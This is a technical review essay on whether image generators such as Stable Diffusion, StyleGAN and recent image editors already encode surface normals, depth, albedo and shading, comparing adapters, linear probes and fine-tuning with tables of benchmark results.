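The colour shift is the drift towards medium brightness that Lin and colleagues traced to the part of the clean latent that remains in Stable Diffusion's noisiest training inputs. The shift may go unnoticed in a landscape, but it causes errors in a normal map because the colours encode the surface normals. Suppose the map stores each component n of the normal as the colour value (n + 1)/2. A wall that faces the camera has the normal (0, 0, 1) and the colour (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the red value rises by 0.1 across the wall, the colour decodes to (0.2, 0, 1), about 11° from the correct direction. That error would be almost as large as the one-pass adapter's median error.

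Du and colleagues made a separate change for each problem. To address the misalignment, they gave the U-Net the photograph's latent at every step, alongside the noisy latent of the map. The idea came from InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits pictures according to written instructions. The U-Net's first layer needs extra weights to receive the photograph's latent, and the published code takes their starting values from InstructPix2Pix. *Intrinsic LoRA*, a shorter workshop version of the paper by Du, Kolkin and colleagues, describes the addition as a layer that is not learned. The extra weights are not trained in this experiment, but their starting values were learned when other researchers trained InstructPix2Pix to follow an input picture.

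For the colour shift, they adopted the remedy of Lin and colleagues, which is to train with pure noise at the last timestep. This does not work for a network that predicts noise, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the input is pure noise, the network can simply copy it and make no error, without predicting anything about the map. They therefore switched to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which predicts the velocity

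v = √ᾱₜ · ε − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z₀

With pure noise, ᾱₜ is 0 and v is −z₀, so the network has to predict the clean latent even at the first step.

The repaired version gives sharp maps that line up with the photograph and have much less colour shift. Some of the remaining shift depended on the strength of classifier-free guidance. Du and colleagues set the guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the two predictions, to 3. At 5 and above the colours shifted severely, and at 1 the network sometimes misread parts of the scene, such as a staircase. They used 25 denoising steps, though the maps hardly changed after 10.

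On photographs, the repaired version is still less accurate than a single pass, with a median error for normals of 19.08° compared with 12.54°. Du and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they hope better samplers and newer generators will close it.

Part of the gap probably comes from the difference between averaging and sampling. A photograph leaves some of the scene uncertain, so several maps are plausible. A single-pass network trained to minimize squared error learns to output their average. If the plausible values at some point have a variance of σ², the average has an expected squared error of σ². A sampler picks one of the plausible maps, which is sharper than the average. But the pick and the truth both vary around the average, so the expected squared error is 2σ². Sampling can therefore raise the RMS error by a factor of up to √2, or about 1.41, even if the sampler works perfectly.

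On the DIODE photographs, the RMS error for depth was 1.30 times as high with many steps, which is within this limit. On generated pictures it was 1.73 times as high, so there must be other causes too. These may include the remaining colour shift and guidance, which moves the output away from the distribution the network learned. The two versions also use different releases of Stable Diffusion, so the comparison does not isolate the number of steps.

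*LumiX* (2026) keeps maps aligned in another way. It adapts FLUX, a diffusion transformer, to generate a picture together with its albedo, depth, normals and irradiance, which is the light that reaches each surface. It shares the attention queries among all five outputs and trains low-rank corrections only for the keys and values. The queries determine which other positions each position draws information from, so sharing them should make a chair less likely to appear in different places in different maps.

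### Which layers and what rank

Du and colleagues also tried adapters on only some of the U-Net's attention layers. Adapting all the attention layers worked best, and training with adapters on the middle block alone did not converge.

Adapting the middle block fails even though Chen and colleagues could read depth from it with a linear probe, if less accurately than from the layers after it. Unlike a probe, an adapter has to make the rest of the network turn the information into a map, and the layers after the middle block still have their original weights, which are suited to generating pictures. The skip connections also carry details around the middle block, so an adapter there cannot remove a carpet's pattern from them, although the pattern does not belong in a depth map.

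The number of trainable weights may matter as well. The middle block has one self-attention and one cross-attention layer, which hold about a tenth of the full adapter's 1.59 million weights. Its 8×8 grid is also too coarse to specify an outline. The result therefore shows only that changing the middle block is not enough to recover normals, and the block may still contain information about them.

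The effect of rank is small and irregular. These are the results for normals on DIODE, with 4,000 training photographs in each case:

| Rank | Added weights | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 22.28° |
| 4 | 0.08% | 22.57° |
| 8 | 0.17% | 20.31° |
| 16 | 0.34% | 21.17° |
| 32 | 0.68% | 21.84° |

Rank 2 is only 2° worse than rank 8, with a quarter of the weights. Rank 4 does no better than rank 2, and rank 32 is not the best, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training. The best of the five results, 20.31°, is also the main result for Stable Diffusion, measured on the same evaluation photographs, so it may look slightly better than it should.

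### Other generators, and the scores for albedo and shading

Du and colleagues applied the same method to two versions of StyleGAN and to VQGAN, which composes a picture from a learned set of codes. In StyleGAN, the adapters adjust the layers that convert w into settings for each part of the generator. If A is the matrix of such a layer, the earlier method gives A·(w + d) = A·w + A·d, which adds the same A·d for every scene. An adapter gives A·w + U·(L·w), so the added term depends on the scene. In VQGAN, they adapted the attention layers of the decoder that turns the codes into a picture. All adapters had rank 8 and increased the number of weights by less than 0.6%.

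These generators cannot easily take a photograph as input. Du and colleagues therefore generated 500 pictures with each, then reused the same random numbers with the adapter switched on to get the maps. For Stable Diffusion they used 1,000 pictures generated from various prompts. The scenes are not real and have no measured ground truth, so the table shows only how well the maps agree with those from Omnidata, ZoeDepth and Paradigms.

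| Generator | Training pictures | Normals, mean error | Depth, RMS | Albedo, RMS | Shading, RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 19.97° | 0.1819 | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Faces | 16.93° | 0.1530 | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.28° | 0.1337 | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Bedrooms | 13.94° | 0.0897 | 0.0270 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.09° | 0.2175 | 0.1065 | 0.0119 |
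| Stable Diffusion, one pass | Mixed | 16.63° | 0.1179 | 0.0487 | 0.0118 |
| Stable Diffusion, many steps | Mixed | 21.41° | 0.2042 | 0.0881 | 0.0099 |

The method produced maps from every generator, and Du and colleagues judged their quality by eye. They rated all four properties as good for both versions of Stable Diffusion and for the StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. On faces, they rated the depth maps from all three generators lower, along with VQGAN's normals. They judged StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet a failure on all four properties. Many of its pictures are badly distorted, so there may be no coherent scene to recover.

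Rows with different training pictures are hard to compare. A portrait covers a small range of distances, which makes it easy to get the depth roughly right. StyleGAN-XL placed 94% of the depth values in its faces within a factor of 1.25 of ZoeDepth's, but the depth maps didn't look good. Stable Diffusion had a harder test than the others because its adapters were trained on photographs and tested on generated pictures of all kinds. The other adapters were trained and tested on the same kind of generated picture.

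The median errors for normals on these generated pictures are puzzling. For the bedrooms, Du and colleagues report a median of 24.76°, well above the mean of 13.94°. If both figures describe the same pixels, half of the pixels are off by at least 24.76° and the other half can be off by only about 3° on average, which is rare for a predictor. Du and colleagues may have calculated the two figures differently, and the means are probably the safer guide.

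The scores in this table are the only ones for albedo and shading. Du and colleagues did not compare the adapters' output with measured albedo or shading, and labelled data of that kind is hard to find. Paradigms supplied both the training labels and the test labels. If it wrongly labels a dark rug as shadow, an adapter that makes the same error scores better than one that doesn't.

The shading scores also don't separate good maps from bad ones. StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet has an error of 0.0119, almost the same as one-pass Stable Diffusion's 0.0118, although its shading maps were rated as a failure. Among the three face generators, the better ones have lower errors for normals and depth but higher errors for shading. The many-step version of Stable Diffusion has a lower shading error than the single pass, although it is worse at everything else. The albedo scores are only slightly more informative.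 The failed generator has the largest error, 0.1065, but many-step Stable Diffusion, whose albedo maps were rated as good, is close at 0.0881. The evidence that Stable Diffusion can output a correct shading map therefore rests mainly on example pictures.

One could at least check whether the albedo and shading maps multiply to give the picture, as Bhattad and colleagues did for StyleGAN. Du and colleagues trained the two adapters separately and report no such check. *DNF-Intrinsic* (2025), a later method for photographs of rooms, includes a similar requirement in its training. It predicts the scene's properties without adding noise to the photograph, and a second network has to render the original photograph from those properties.

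## Whether adapters reveal knowledge or teach it

An adapter that turns photographs into good normal maps may be using something the generator already computed, or it may have learned to estimate normals during its own training. The maps look the same either way. A linear probe leaves much less room for doubt because it does not change the network. Du and colleagues kept their adapters and labelled data small to avoid introducing new knowledge. They conclude that generators learn intrinsic images as a by-product of learning to make pictures.

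### Random weights, few labels and better generators

Du and colleagues repeated the training on a U-Net with random weights, and the adapted network failed to produce surface normals. The adapter and the autoencoder therefore cannot do the task by themselves. But this control is a weak test, because the adapter corrects only the attention layers, so all the convolutions stayed random and scrambled the photograph. Such a network would probably fail at almost any visual task. The control shows that the adapter needs a trained network, but that network might supply only generally useful features, such as edges and object parts, from which the adapter learns normals.

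The small number of labels is better evidence that the adapter reveals existing knowledge. It produced recognisable normals after training on 250 labelled photographs, while Omnidata, which supplied the labels, had trained on more than 12 million. The adapter can hardly have learned the whole task from scratch with so few. However, each label is a complete map, which the autoencoder compresses to 16,384 numbers, so 250 labels provide about 4.1 million target values for the adapter's 1.59 million weights. Many of these values are nearly redundant because neighbouring points often face the same way.

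Learning from a few examples also doesn't prove that the network knew the answer beforehand. People commonly use small adapters to teach Stable Diffusion a new person's face from a few dozen photographs. The network cannot have known that face, but it knows enough about faces in general to learn a new one quickly. The same could be true of surface normals.

Du and colleagues also trained the same adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. Both the normals and the generated pictures improved from version to version, so trained U-Nets do not all do equally well. But version 1.2 continues the training of 1.1, and 1.5 continues that of 1.2, so the comparison covers only three stages of one network's training. Longer training may have taught the network more about scenes, or it may have improved its features for most purposes.

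The other evidence for a link with image quality comes from three face generators. FID here compares generated faces with real ones, and a lower score is better.

| Generator | FID of the faces | Normals, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 19.97° |
| StyleGAN-v2 | 3.62 | 16.93° |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 15.28° |

Three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in architecture and adapter size. The labels are a further problem, because Omnidata produced them from the generated faces. Omnidata probably makes fewer odd errors on realistic faces than on distorted ones, which would make the better generator's labels easier to match even if that generator encoded no more about surfaces than the others.

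### Linear probe, adapter and full fine-tuning

Du and colleagues compared the adapter with a linear probe like the one Chen and colleagues used, and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the network's weights. The table gives the mean error for surface normals.

| Labelled photographs | Linear probe | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.10° | 27.73° | 34.40° |
| 1,000 | 28.45° | 22.22° | 25.19° |
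| 4,000 | 28.52° | 20.31° | 28.03° |
| 16,000 | 28.22° | 21.26° | 27.39° |

The probe improves by less than 1° with 64 times as many labels, so a shortage of labels does not limit it. A weighted sum of one layer's activations apparently cannot predict normals much more accurately than this. The adapter improves by 7.4° between 250 and 4,000 labels.

Du and colleagues suggest, much as El Banani and colleagues did, that a probe on one layer misses information held in others. If one layer encodes how far a surface tilts up or down and another how far it turns left or right, a probe on either layer would recover only one of the two angles that define the surface normal. An adapter can combine them because it acts on all the attention layers.

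It is also possible that no combination of layers contains the normals, and that the adapter learns to compute them from something else, most obviously depth. Unlike a probe, the adapted network can compare neighbouring positions, so it could learn to turn depth into normals even if the original network never did.

A linear probe on all 16 self-attention layers together would help to decide between these explanations. With every grid enlarged to the same size, the probe would take 12,480 inputs per position and use 37,440 weights to predict the three components of a normal, about 2% as many weights as the adapter. If its error came close to 20°, the normals would already have been present, spread over the layers. Du and colleagues report no such probe. The larger probe of El Banani and colleagues did recover fairly good normals from several blocks of a frozen Stable Diffusion, but its nonlinear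 convolutional layers could also have derived them from depth.

The adapter's lead over the probe grows from 1.4° with 250 labels to 8.2° with 4,000. This looks more like learning, because an adapter that only had to expose normals the network already computes might be expected to gain most of its lead with few labels. The evidence isn't decisive, though. The adapter has about 400 times as many weights as a normals probe on a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, so it may need more examples to find even a solution that already exists.

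The small gap weakens the argument from few labels. Du and colleagues describe linear probes as performing poorly, yet the 250-label adapter is hardly more accurate on average. Its maps may look more convincing because the autoencoder's decoder renders them sharply, whereas a probe's map is enlarged from a coarse grid. That coarseness probably also explains some of the adapter's lead at 4,000 labels. The comparison doesn't include the error from using one average normal map for every photograph, so it is unclear how much either method captures at 250 labels beyond rules such as "floors point up".

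With full fine-tuning, the error rises from 25.19° to 28.03° when the number of labels goes from 1,000 to 4,000. More labels of the same kind should not make a well-trained network worse, so the training was probably unstable, perhaps because of a poor learning rate. Du and colleagues conclude that adapters recover intrinsic images better than fine-tuning does, but later systems that train all the weights of a generator are very accurate, so it is safer to conclude that this particular fine-tuning went badly.

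### The same adapter on DINOv2

With adapters amounting to only 0.26% of its weights, DINOv2 estimated normals about as accurately as Stable Diffusion, although it never learned to generate images. This is consistent with the claim that Stable Diffusion encodes normals, but it undermines the explanation that it does so because it learned to generate images. Training on very many images may be enough, whether the task is to generate them or to recognise what they show. The result also doesn't settle the main question of whether both networks already contain normals or are just good starting points for learning them.

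Learning to generate may have given Stable Diffusion a different advantage, a decoder that already produces clean edges and smooth surfaces. For DINOv2, a linear layer has to produce the maps from the features, and Du and colleagues saw visible discontinuities in those maps.

### Image editors that need no adapter

One can avoid teaching the network anything by asking for the map in words. When Du and colleagues tried this in 2023, instructing InstructPix2Pix to turn a photograph into a surface normal map, it returned nearly the original photograph. Liu, Lin and Chen (2026) found in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* that newer image editors do much better. They tested three models on the indoor photographs of NYU Depth v2 without changing the models' weights.

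| Editor | Normals, mean error | Depth within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 17.69° | 59.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 20.51° | 75.6% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 67.86° | 82.2% |

FireRed's normals are more accurate than those of Marigold, a diffusion model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict normals. Liu and colleagues report an error of 20.86° for Marigold. They did help the editing models slightly, by using five photographs with known normals to work out which colour stood for which direction.

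The order of the three editors is reversed for depth. LongCat produced the best depth maps but often responded to the request for normals with a stylised picture. A model that gets depth roughly right probably has some information about which way surfaces face, so LongCat may have failed on normals mainly by misinterpreting the prompt. An adapter that fixed this would teach LongCat more about the output format than about geometry. The output format is probably also part of what adapters teach Stable Diffusion, since training on captions and pictures would not by itself lead a model to use red for "left".

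The depth scores may also understate how much depth information the editors encode. Liu and colleagues fitted the brightness of each map to distance in metres with a scale and an offset. If an editor outputs inverse depth, as many published depth maps do, even a perfect map cannot be fitted exactly this way. The mismatch is greater in scenes with a wider range of distances, which may partly explain why the best editor got only 55% of depth values within a factor of 1.25 on outdoor photographs.

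The results show that recent editors can produce these maps without an adapter, but not that they learned to do so from making ordinary pictures. The editors may well have seen depth and normal maps in training, since both are common on the web and as examples for image editing.

*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) argues that tuning reveals knowledge the model already has. It presents Vision Banana, a closed model that its developers made by tuning Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to output depth, normals and object masks.

 

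*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* credits its depth results to geometric knowledge in the base model, and notes that the depth training used only synthetic scenes. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the paper gives no scores for the base model before tuning, so readers cannot tell how much the tuning added.

*Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from before and after tuning for a segmentation task, in which the model has to mark the region that a question refers to. The score measures the average overlap with the correct region. The paper quotes 70.2 for the untuned Nano Banana Pro and 79.3 for Vision Banana, its tuned version, which also had help from a language model. In the paper's own experiment, similar tuning raised the score of an open generator, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, from 24.1 to 67.9. Whether tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it can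 therefore differ between generators, since Nano Banana Pro had most of the ability before tuning, while FLUX.2 Klein either lacked it or could not express it.

### Why accuracy after long training says less

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly built depth estimators from image generators, aiming mainly for accuracy. Marigold was the first of these and fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion on 74,000 synthetic pictures. *Edit2Perceive* (Shi, Song and Shou, 2025) trained all the transformer weights of the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) used rank-128 adapters on Qwen-Image-Edit. *EagleDepth* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used rank-256 adapters on FLUX.2 Klein 4B and trained a second network to produce the fine detail.

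The table shows the share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth on NYU Depth v2. None of these systems was trained on that dataset, but the studies align predictions with the true depths in different ways, so small differences between scores mean little.

| System | Weights trained | Labelled pictures | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image-Edit | None | 0 | 82.2% |
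| Marigold | Whole U-Net | 74,000 | 96.4% |
| Edit2Perceive | Whole transformer | 74,000 | 97.6% |
| Marigold V2 | Rank-128 adapters, later also the autoencoder's decoder | 74,000 | 98.0% |
| EagleDepth | Rank-256 adapters and a separate decoder | 536,000 | 98.5% |
| Open Vision Banana 9B | Whole transformer | 2.1 million, for all tasks | 97.4% |

On a 1,280×1,280 matrix like those in Stable Diffusion, an adapter of rank 256 would have 655,360 numbers, or 40% as many as the matrix itself, compared with 1.25% at rank 8. The share is smaller on the wider matrices of FLUX.2, but a rank-256 adapter still has far more room to learn something new than a rank-8 one.

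With enough labels and enough weights, a network can learn to estimate depth whatever it knew at the start. Its final accuracy then depends on the labels, the loss and the length of training as well as on the original generator. The recent studies show how much each of these matters:

- **Length of training.** Pavlovic and colleagues extended the first stage of training from 30,000 to 160,000 updates on the same pictures. The absolute relative error, averaged over five datasets, fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.
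- **Loss.** Chai and colleagues first compared the predicted latent with the latent of the correct map, then compared the decoded maps instead. This change alone cut the adapted model's error on the ETH3D dataset from 4.5% to 3.6%.
- **Training data.** Jadon and colleagues trained one version of their 9B model without data from the test benchmarks and another with some of it. The mean error for normals on NYU Depth v2 was 19.85° for the first and 13.51° for the second, although the second also had a different data mixture and loss.

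The starting network still matters. Shi and colleagues gave identical training for depth to FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, and FLUX.1, the text-to-image generator with the same architecture. In the basic setup, the editor's error on NYU Depth v2 was 5.1%, against 6.8% for the generator. Its error on surface normals was also lower, at 15.8° against 16.6°. Only the earlier training differed, so the editor must have already learned something useful.

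The editor's advantage need not come from knowledge of geometry. The editor had already learned to take a picture as input and keep its layout, while the generator, FLUX.1, had to learn this during the depth training. The advantage also shrank when Shi and colleagues improved the loss and the depth scale. On KITTI street scenes, the editor's error was 27% lower than the generator's in the basic setup but only 6% lower with the full recipe, so better training can hide a difference between two starting models.

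Pavlovic and colleagues made a broader comparison by applying their losses to three generators. The average depth error was 7.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.9% for FLUX.2 Klein and 4.1% for Qwen-Image-Edit. The newer models are better starting points than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they are also much larger. The gap between FLUX.2 and Qwen may come from the length of training. Qwen's error was also 4.9% after 30,000 updates, the length of the paper's ablation experiments, though it is unclear whether the FLUX.2 run was one of them.

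The number of labels a system needs is more informative about its starting network than the system's final accuracy is. By this measure, image generators and DINOv2 both do well. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, Depth Anything V2, a depth estimator that starts from DINOv2, had an error of 5.4% on NYU Depth v2 after training on 54,000 pictures. Marigold, which starts from an image generator, had an error of 5.5% after training on 74,000. On ETH3D, however, Marigold's error was about half that of Depth Anything V2, so the two starting networks are not interchangeable.

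### Albedo estimators built from generators

Outside evidence would help most for albedo, because Du and colleagues scored their albedo maps only against the method that had supplied the labels. *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching* (Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues, 2026) compares recent estimators on several datasets. For InteriorVerse and Hypersim, which contain rendered rooms with known albedo, the score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Higher is better, and 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range. For the photographs in Intrinsic Images in the Wild (IIW), people judged which of two points had the darker surface, and the score is the weighted share of judgements that the map contradicts.

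| Estimator | InteriorVerse, PSNR | Hypersim, PSNR | IIW, contradicted judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 19.5 | 18.2 | 16.7% |
| PRISM | 19.9 | 19.3 | 17.2% |
| PRISM-X | 20.7 | 19.9 | 12.9% |
| DNF-Intrinsic | 21.9 | – | – |
| Corbi and colleagues | 18.3 | 16.7 | 17.9% |

Among the earlier networks in the comparison that did not start from a generator, the best scored 17.4 and 13.5 dB on the rendered rooms, and its output disagreed with 24.8% of the human judgements. Generators therefore seem to be good starting points for estimating albedo too. But the methods also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting network.

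Knowledge can come from outside the image generator, as in PRISM-X, which is PRISM after further training with feedback from multimodal language models. That training cut the contradicted judgements from 17.2% to 12.9%. The improvement may come as much from the language models' information about surfaces as from the image generator.

Corbi and colleagues trained SDXL's U-Net on about 100,000 rendered pictures for 50 passes. They had also tried low-rank adapters, but the training did not converge satisfactorily. Work in 2023 had used only a few thousand photographs and rank-8 adapters, but one unsuccessful attempt with adapters doesn't show that SDXL lacks information about albedo. Their training also rewards albedo maps that reproduce the photograph when multiplied by the shading. This makes the finished maps meet that condition better, but it doesn't show whether SDXL's representation met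 it before this training.

Training on rendered rooms can teach conventions that don't hold for real surfaces. Corbi and colleagues note that Hypersim gives almost zero albedo to many dark objects and to materials such as metal and glass. The albedo version of Marigold V2 was trained on Hypersim's training images and scored 20.8 dB on its test images, higher than any Hypersim score in the table. An estimator that learns to predict almost zero albedo for metal gains accuracy on that test, even if the original generator represented the metal's colour more accurately.
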